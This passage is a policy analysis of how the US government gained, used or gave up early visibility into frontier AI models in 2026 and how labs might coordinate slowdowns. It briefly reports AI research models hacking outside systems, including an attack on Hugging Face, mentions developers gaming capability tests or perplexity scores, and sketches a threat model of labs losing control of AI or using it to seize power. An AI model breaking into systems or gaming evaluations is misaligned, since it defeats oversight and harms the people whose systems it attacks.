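### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

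The US military knew Anthropic's models because it was a customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude was soon running on classified systems. Early in 2026 the Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

In February, the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. At the end of the month, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day later. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

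Pentagon officials had used Claude enough to know what it was good for, and they wanted fewer limits on it. But they were negotiating over a finished product, and nobody had told them that the next model might be dangerous to build. The dispute is good evidence of what a military customer wants, but only weak evidence of what a government would do if it saw a dangerous training run.

### Who used Claude Mythos Preview

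Claude Mythos Preview is a better test of the critics' prediction, because the government dealt with it before the public could use any model of its class. It is unclear when officials first heard of it, but Anthropic was still arranging access for federal agencies in late April, two months after its own staff began using the model.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) waited longest for Mythos Preview, although it had the most obvious defensive use for the model. CISA helps protect civilian government networks and essential services such as power and water. On 11 June, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported that officials had considered having CISA use the model to scan federal networks for unknown flaws. Six days later, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that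 the agency had received the model about a week earlier but had no clear instructions from the White House on how to use it.

CISA got Mythos Preview about 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff did, and at about the same time as the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class. The agency was also short of staff to use the model. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that budget cuts had removed about a third of CISA's workforce, or roughly 1,000 employees, and that the agency planned to hire a little over 300.

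The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, had access to the stronger Mythos 5. Parts of the agency lost that access in June after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The government was thus using Anthropic's most capable models while its lawyers argued in court that the company was a supply chain risk.

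The administration also approved the list of other organisations that could have an early Mythos model. Officials spent much of the spring working out who inside and outside the government should have it. They did not publicly ask Anthropic to slow its work on the next model.

### The June 2026 executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Most of the order's deadlines concern cyber defence. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen military and civilian networks, help hospitals, banks and local utilities get better security tools, and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws.

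The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. A developer can ask whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days (an earlier draft allowed 90) before releasing it to other trusted partners, which they can choose together.

The director of the NSA decides which models need review, using a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability. The NSA has the expertise for this, but it also carries out cyberattacks, so it has more use for models that are good at hacking than almost anyone. A model that was mediocre at hacking but superb at AI research might never qualify for review, although automated AI research is the development that most worries advocates of a slowdown.

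The 2026 order requires less of companies than the government did in 2023, when they had to report a large training run while they were still planning it. Under the new order, a company may show the government a model in the last month before partners receive it, or not show it at all. Democratic Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but complained, in a statement quoted by O'Brien (2026), that the administration was having to "redo something it hastily dismantled", which overstates how much the order restores.

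Trump's stated aims are also hard to reconcile with a slowdown. The order promises a cybersecurity effort that enhances "our global AI dominance" and rules out mandatory licensing of AI development or release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. A government that sees AI this way has good reasons to want early access even if it never intends to slow AI development.

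### Choosing the customers

Ten days after signing the order, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later that month it persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to approved customers. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report that officials cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July. This was about two weeks after the preview for some 20 customers began.

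The clearinghouse opened on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It collects reports of software flaws from government and industry, ranks them by urgency and coordinates the repairs, but cannot order a company to fix anything. Its members include the White House, CISA, the Treasury and the Pentagon, according to *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026). At the launch, officials had not settled which agency would run it daily or how it would protect the data. The lack of a data protection plan was serious because a list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to attackers if it became public. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government had promised too much, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to repair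 first.

Anthropic had chosen which organisations could use Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. In July the administration also began using Gold Eagle to decide who could join either programme, according to two CNBC sources cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

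In early August, officials finished the framework for reviewing models but did not publish it. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details remained confidential, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered, which companies had seen it, or whether a developer that joined could still share models with foreign governments.

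That last uncertainty matters most to Britain. In September the US government asked that American agencies test new models before UK AISI does. UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch. If American testers now take most of the time between a model's completion and its release, British testers will have less, unless the developer postpones the release. The request did not by itself stop Britain from testing anything. But a coordinated slowdown between states would require governments to share what they know, and the US government was using its position to learn about new models before its closest ally did.

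### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies promise to set up for frontier models:

- The company's staff monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that models do not break into outside systems.
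- A separate team inside the company checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Its checks start during training, earlier than those under the June order, and cover more than hacking. But the reports go to the company's own directors, so the accord gives governments no new information about unreleased models.

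Trump may create another way for the government to get information. He said that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise", and that he would name somebody to oversee the agreement, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The committee would have a better view of unreleased models than any federal body has had since 2025 if it could read the outside auditors' reports, but if it only met executives, it would depend on what they chose to tell it.

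Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies were already taking some of the promised measures. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" would reduce the danger.

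On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Three of the accord's four layers consist of people who work for the company or sit on its board, and they can fail in the same way. The outside auditor might do better, provided the company cannot replace an auditor it dislikes.

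### Thirteen episodes

The table lists the main times the US government had, sought or gave up visibility into AI models, and classifies each decision by its main effect.

| Date | What officials saw | How early | What they decided | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to January 2025 | Training plans, security and test results | From planning onward | Ended the reporting duty | None of the six |
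| Since 2024 | Unreleased American models | Shortly before release | Tested them and reported the results | None of the six |
| From September 2025 | Published Chinese models | After release | Compared them with American models | Measuring foreign rivals |
| February 2026 | Claude on classified systems | After deployment | Demanded wider military use, then cut Anthropic off | Buying or using the model |
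| Spring 2026 | Mythos Preview | Before public release | Approved a list of 111 organisations | Choosing customers |
| June 2026 | Mythos Preview | 9 weeks after its announcement | Let CISA have it | Strengthening defences |
| June 2026 | Mythos Preview's hacking ability | 8 weeks after its announcement | Ordered better network security and a clearinghouse | Strengthening defences |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Before and after release | Barred foreign users, which led Anthropic to withdraw both | Restricting release |
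| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | By the month of its release | Let the NSA use it, then limited that use | Buying or using the model |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Before release | Asked OpenAI to stagger the launch | Restricting release |
| July 2026 | Models in Glasswing and Daybreak | Before wider release | Began approving the companies' partners | Choosing customers |
| September 2026 | New American models | Before release | Asked to test them ahead of UK AISI | Choosing who gets access |
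| September 2026 | Nothing new | Not applicable | Left the checks to the companies | None of the six |

Ten of the 13 decisions fit one of the six categories. If the UK AISI request counts as a choice of customers, the totals are:

| Main effect | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Slowing development | 0 |
| Restricting release | 2 |
| Choosing customers | 3 |
| Strengthening defences | 2 |
| Buying or using the model | 2 |
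| Measuring foreign rivals | 1 |

Competition, purchases and access account for six of the ten cases, so the critics are right, by a narrow margin, that governments "mostly" use early knowledge in these ways. The other four were attempts to protect people from dangerous models, though the order against Fable 5 was probably a mistake. The totals depend on how one divides events. Counting Gold Eagle separately from the order that created it would make defensive decisions as common as choices of customers, and GPT-5.6's staggered launch was partly a choice of customers too.

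However one divides these events, none of them was a public decision to make a company train more slowly or do less research. Officials may have made such requests in private, and the unpublished framework could contain a provision for them, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described one.

### The critics' case

Some critics think officials want early access mainly for the power it gives them. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the administration has in effect built a licensing system. He says it decides, mostly in secret and without a law from Congress, which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He imagines a president naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee, or holding back one company's model while approving a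 model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

These examples are hypothetical, but the administration already exercises all the powers that this kind of favouritism requires. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June order against Fable 5 arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether officials feared the model or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The James Madison Institute predicts more generally that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whoever inherits it. It therefore prefers that labs voluntarily show CAISI their most novel models a few weeks before release.

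Other critics think the restrictions slowed Americans down too much. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on release threatened American innovation and could let Chinese competitors win. If officials accept this argument, every restriction will come under pressure to end quickly. The two in the table ended within three weeks.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, who write as advisers to the administration and not as its critics, give the clearest explanation of how understanding AI models can help a country compete. They argue that armies and companies will not rely on powerful models until they trust them, so the country that best understands its models will be able to use them most widely. They therefore call understanding AI "a prerequisite for sustained AI leadership". They want the president to survey frontier labs every quarter about their best models, including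 those used only internally, partly to learn how far the United States is ahead of its adversaries.

A quarterly survey of internal models is almost exactly what advocates of visibility ask for, though Frazier and Rozenshtein propose it to help the United States win. They also propose that labs agree on conditions under which none of them would deploy a model with certain capabilities, using the part of the Defense Production Act that protects such agreements from antitrust suits. The agreement would restrict release rather than development, but it would be mutual and require the same information. People who want to dominate AI can therefore have their own reasons for some restraint.

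On the day of the accord, Trump told reporters that he had not wanted to do much with China on AI "because we're leading", and asked, "Why would I want to do anything?" Aschenbrenner hoped that an American president who knew the country was well ahead would give up part of the lead to work on safety, but Trump saw the lead as a reason not to cooperate much with China.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of visibility can answer that the government never had the kind of visibility they recommend. Companies gave access voluntarily, to a small part of their work, when a model was nearly finished. On this view, the table is little evidence of what officials would do if they saw the companies' work earlier and in more depth.

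The reply is largely right about timing. In nine of the ten classified decisions, officials were dealing with a model that its developer had already announced, released or prepared for release. The tenth, the request about UK AISI, concerned models not yet announced, but it too covered only testing before release. By then the developer has spent the money on training, and officials can no longer slow that training. They can still decide who may use the model and how to defend against it, and those are the decisions they made.

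The tests mainly showed officials that models were good at hacking. That danger comes from the people who use a model, so it makes sense to restrict users and repair software. Restricting customers would do nothing to reduce the danger if a lab's AI systems were about to take over its research. Nobody knows how a government would react to learning this, because no official is publicly known to have been in that position.

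Ten decisions without a slowdown are weaker evidence that officials are unwilling to slow development if those officials had only late, narrow access to models. Suppose officials are willing, and with early, deep access would slow development in 30% of their decisions. The chance of seeing no slowdown in ten decisions would then be 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the record would be strong evidence against such willingness. If late, narrow access gives them a good opportunity only 5% of the time, the chance is 0.95^10, or about 60%, and the record is weak evidence. These percentages are invented, and the calculation treats the ten decisions as independent, although they influenced one another.

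The reply is weaker when it treats the poor quality of access as bad luck. The Trump administration inherited a duty to report training plans and abolished it. In June 2026, knowing what Mythos could do, it created a voluntary review that covered only hacking. If it had wanted an early and deep view, it would have asked for one. By that summer it was becoming harder to argue, in officials' defence, that they did not yet know enough to realise they needed to know more.

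OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July is the best test of how governments use early knowledge of AI models. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still inside the company, so officials learned that development itself could be dangerous and that controlling customers would not have helped. They knew this before they finished the August framework and ten weeks before the accord. They could have asked for embedded evaluators at OpenAI or for reports on training runs. The accord covers models that break into outside systems during training, but it leaves the companies to watch for them.

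This case is also only a partial test of the defenders' claim, because officials got their information after the attack, from the company responsible, and nobody in government had followed the warning signs in May. An official who had watched those signs accumulate might have pushed for more than an accord. Still, officials had months to respond to what they learned, and they chose not to look further inside the labs.

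The evidence is also narrow because one administration, led by a president who campaigned against AI regulation, made all ten of the classified decisions. Its successors might use the same knowledge differently. Biden's officials had the earliest access and announced no slowdown, but they saw few models that would have justified one. The EU's AI Office is not trying to win an AI race, so its decisions over the next few years will be a better guide to what a regulator does with early knowledge.

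No government has yet tried early, deep visibility on a dangerous model, so the claim that it could make a slowdown more likely has not been disproved. But the lack of a test is not evidence for the claim. Advocates also face a practical problem, because the governments that could demand this visibility would first have to want it.

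## Slowing down without government visibility

No government has publicly used what it learned about an unreleased model to slow development, but companies slowed some of their own work in 2026. They knew what their models could do and didn't need permission to stop, so some slowdowns don't require government visibility. A coordinated slowdown is harder because each company also needs a reason to believe that the others have slowed down.

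### Three pauses in 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). Four weeks earlier, it had disclosed that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI began a wider pause, and from 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

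Anthropic delayed training without an incident prompting it. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei wanted at least six weeks to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) explains alignment as making AI behave in line with human values and intent. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

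Neither company made its pause conditional on a rival's, so none of the three was a coordinated slowdown. The industry came closest to one on 12 September, when Amodei called on every developer to slow down. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. But a chief executive can endorse a slowdown without committing to a particular pace.

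One company's restraint might also spread without an agreement. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives hiring as an example. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic influences others most when it is ahead, so it spreads the race to superintelligence along with its safety practices. Competition for recruits may well lead a rival to publish more safety research, but it seems much less likely to make one give up six weeks of training.

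### How much time the pauses bought

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

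The project simulates how AI takes over more and more of AI research and speeds it up. It estimates a policy's effect by comparing when AI reaches certain abilities with and without that policy. The simulation of Anthropic's delay postpones only the pretraining run, while the rest of the company's research and development continues.

A much simpler calculation than the project's shows how six weeks can shrink to a few days. Suppose the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does. Without it for 42 days, the company loses 42 × (s − 1) days of work at the old speed, which it can make up at the new speed in

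42 × (s − 1) / s days.

The six-week delay sets research back by 2.4 days if the new model makes research 6% faster, and by 21 days if it doubles the speed. The estimate of two to three days therefore matches a model that speeds up research by roughly 5 to 8%. This calculation counts only lost research. If the postponed model would have been the first dangerous one, the whole six weeks would count as delay.

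Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's latest simulation. Its results and Lifland's are for different milestones, but both suggest that a waiting period for every new model achieves more than delaying one training run.

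| Measure | Modelled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks to fully automated AI research; 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
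| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | 2 months to fully automated AI research; 3.5–5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |

Over several generations of models, the total delay is shorter than the sum of the waits because researchers keep using their current best model during each wait. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude will come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, but the delay in the simulation is 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

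All these figures depend on one group's simulation, and Lifland stresses that his estimates for waiting periods are very uncertain. The group also favours a much longer pause. Still, its explanation for the small effect is convincing. A company that keeps doing research during a delay will have better methods when training starts.

Anthropic's development had also sped up before the delay. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports on a study by METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR analysed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the change.

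METR compared Anthropic's pace with its pace a year earlier, so the estimate can't show whether the company slowed down after Amodei's appeal on 12 September. The data also end before the training delay. But a company that worked at double last year's pace for 46 weeks and stopped for six would still make 92 weeks' worth of last year's progress in a year.

The public learned this without any government involvement, from METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic had invited in. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. Outsiders can evidently measure a lab's pace if the lab lets them, and companies could use such measurements to check on each other.

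### A shared auditor

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how developers might coordinate a pause. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models and stops publishing related research. The other developers hear of the failure and do the same. The first developer then investigates and adds safeguards, and work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold.

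Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to organise a coordinated pause: developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with each other, hire the same auditor, or be required to pause by law. They thought a law should come eventually but found the shared auditor especially promising in the meantime. The auditor would test every company's models and tell the other companies when a model failed, so competitors would not have to show each other their work. In 2023 the only organisation that seemed able to fill this role was ARC Evals, which later became METR.

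The scheme gives companies new ways to cheat. The leader could trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals, and a laggard might want one to catch up. Developers could also train their models to pass the tests. If a company expects to gain $10 billion by breaking a pause, a $2 billion contractual penalty will not stop it, so Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue.

A pause that limits only the size of training runs also lets engineers keep improving their methods on small models, then apply all the improvements at once when large runs resume. The resulting jump in capability could surprise everyone, including the auditor.

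Developers could instead agree on a published measurement. OpenAI proposed common limits based partly on perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) then considered a simple version in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They thought it would help, but less than other methods. A developer could get a misleadingly weak score for a very capable model by, for example, making it never use the letter Z. An auditor with access to the model could notice the trick, but a rival that saw only the published score could not.

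### Opening internal models to competitors

A 2026 proposal called internal model transparency is meant to make companies want to slow down. Once a lab used a new model internally, it would also have to offer the model to researchers at competing labs. The first lab to build a model that is good at AI research could then no longer use it to pull ahead in everything else.

Suppose two labs can each spend 6 on a model that speeds up AI research. If only one does, it gains a lead worth 10 and its rival loses 10, but if both do, neither has a lead.

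| | The other lab builds | The other lab doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| Today: build | −6 | 4 |
| Today: don't build | −10 | 0 |
| With sharing: build | −6 | −6 |
| With sharing: don't build | 0 | 0 |

Today the labs face a prisoner's dilemma, so both build. With sharing, a lab pays 6 to build the model and gains no lead, so each would rather wait for the other to build it. This free-riding slows research down.

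This result no longer holds if a lab can also earn 8 by selling the model to customers. The lab then makes a profit of 2 even when it has to share, so it builds. Coding models earn a great deal, and the proposal acknowledges that labs would keep developing them. The rival then gets a better research tool for free and catches up. At first, the rule could therefore speed up AI development overall, and a slowdown would be harder to arrange because more labs would be close to the frontier.

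A lab might also offer competitors a weakened version of its model, or charge so much that they could hardly use it. Both are easier to detect than a secret model, because competitors cannot complain about being denied a model they don't know exists. To detect a secret model, someone would have to look inside the lab, so visibility is still needed, though an independent auditor could do this instead of a government official.

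Sharing would benefit safety by letting labs look for problems in each other's models. The strongest model in the Hugging Face attack was an OpenAI research prototype, and safety teams at Anthropic or Google DeepMind might have found problems in it that OpenAI missed. But they could hardly have done so without learning enough about a competitor's work to raise antitrust concerns.

### The antitrust obstacle

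Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including many to limit output, as illegal "per se", so companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that a joint delay of AI models could fall into this category. If it does not, a court would apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the agreement's effects on competition, but arguments about public safety tend to do badly under that test too. European law has a similar ban.

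Companies say that antitrust concerns already limit what they discuss. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. He testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to spot distillation of their models, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. Companies can also use antitrust as an excuse, and Just Security acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also keep them from cooperating.

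On 18 September, six days after Amodei's appeal, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The subscribers may have trouble proving this, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour by competitors is not enough to support a claim of conspiracy. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against the private talks that a real agreement would need.

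Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. On 23 July, four members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill that would go further. It would protect companies that jointly delay the development or release of AI to address serious security risks, including help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that leads to such dangers. An article in Just Security argues that guidance from regulators would be useful but insufficient, because it cannot stop lawsuits by private parties or claims under state law. The article is not neutral, since its writers helped to develop the proposal, but the September lawsuit is the kind of case it describes.

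Sam Altman, by contrast, said that safety work need not wait for an antitrust waiver. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for its *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. An exemption would let dominant companies agree to hold back better products, which could keep prices high and protect them from competition. The dishonest pause that Alaga and Schuett describe is an example of how companies might abuse an exemption.

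The bill tries to prevent this by making companies notify the Justice Department before a joint delay and prove in court, if challenged, that they acted in good faith and only to reduce the listed risks. The department could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase those risks. Officials would have to know what the companies had found in their models to judge whether a delay was likely to do so. The clearest legal route to a slowdown among companies would therefore give the government some visibility as a by-product.

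Companies have ways to avoid the antitrust problem without a new law. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, suggest that each company could independently promise to pause if its own tests found a danger, or that an auditor could pass warnings between competitors so that they never talk directly. An independent promise is weaker than an agreement, because a company can drop it without breaking its word to anyone else.

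### Telling the public as well as the government

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo considers it dangerous for a government to learn everything about a lab and tell nobody. He guesses that the public usually hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists, and he expects companies to lengthen this delay as they approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

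Kokotajlo expects the company's leaders to tell the White House about the secret project, partly to protect themselves. A president who first learned of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knew and approved would more likely treat the whistleblower as a traitor. A few dozen people would then decide whether the AI was safe, with few outside experts to challenge them because any expert they brought in might leak. If they got it wrong, they could lose control of the AI, and even if they got it right, they would have an obedient system that they could use to take over the government.

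Kokotajlo's remedy is for companies to tell the public what their best internal models can do, through a leaderboard that starts once a model reaches certain scores. Companies would also publish their reasons for thinking their work is safe, take public comments, and let employees criticise those reasons without prior approval. They would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they still use internally. Kokotajlo thinks this could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the search for dangerous flaws.

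The obvious security objection is that even news of a breakthrough can help competitors, and that criminals could learn which capabilities to look for. Kokotajlo replies that China will find out anyway and that the company would keep its weights and code secret. As far as China is concerned, this is a good defense of publishing test scores and safety arguments. It is less convincing for smaller competitors and criminals, who have no comparable spy agencies.

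Giving ten thousand researchers access is much riskier, because some of them could use it for distillation. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. Meserole testified that distillation had helped to cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Monitoring the researchers would help, but companies already try to detect distillation by their customers and sometimes fail. Companies could reduce the risk by publishing scores for everyone and giving access to a smaller group of researchers they have vetted.

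For a coordinated slowdown, public disclosure has an advantage over a confidential report to one government because competitors and foreign states can read it, though they would still need an auditor to confirm the disclosed information. Disclosure can also put pressure on a government that knows about a dangerous model but would rather use it than slow it down. The June order against Fable and the unpublished rules that followed show how hard it is to judge officials' decisions when the evidence stays secret.

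### Which slowdowns need government visibility

The need for government visibility grows with the number of parties and the length of the slowdown.

| Slowdown | Who must see inside the labs | Is government visibility necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| One company, for days or weeks | Its own staff | No |
| Several companies, for weeks or a few months | An auditor they all trust | No, though legal protection may require some |
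| A full pause by law in one country | Auditors who check how companies use their chips | Limited: chip use, but not capabilities |
| A partial slowdown by law in one country | Auditors who check chip use and test internal models | Yes, directly or through the auditors |
| Two or more countries, for months or years | Each government, at home and abroad | Yes, unless a violation would be obvious from outside |

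A single company can pause only for as long as it is willing to let rivals gain on it, which is probably weeks because they are only a few months behind. Several companies can pause for longer if a trusted auditor confirms that they have all slowed down. But the arrangement can fail if one important developer refuses to join, and only a government can make that developer take part.

A legal pause could begin with little information. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could impose one almost immediately by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Officials would not need to know how capable any model was, but auditors would have to check that companies were really serving customers. If penalties were harsh enough, whistleblower protections might suffice.

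The project expects a full pause to be only a stopgap. Its longer-term options include reserving 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. The government would adjust these shares as it learned how fast models were improving. It would need tests of internal models to do this, because progress might show up in them months before any release.

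Countries kept to the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 for a time without agreed verification, but a training run at a secret data centre leaves no trace comparable to that of a large nuclear test. Two governments might still trust each other to slow down for a few weeks, because cheating for so short a time would gain them little. They would need much better evidence of compliance during a slowdown of several years, because a hidden project would have time to take the lead.

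The dispute is therefore in large part about how long a slowdown has to last. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and so requires a deal with China. Amodei has written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he also estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A domestic slowdown would hold China back somewhat, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and fewer new methods to steal. Unless that effect is large, even a slowdown of a year or two would outlast the American lead, and the United States would need a way to know whether China was slowing down too.
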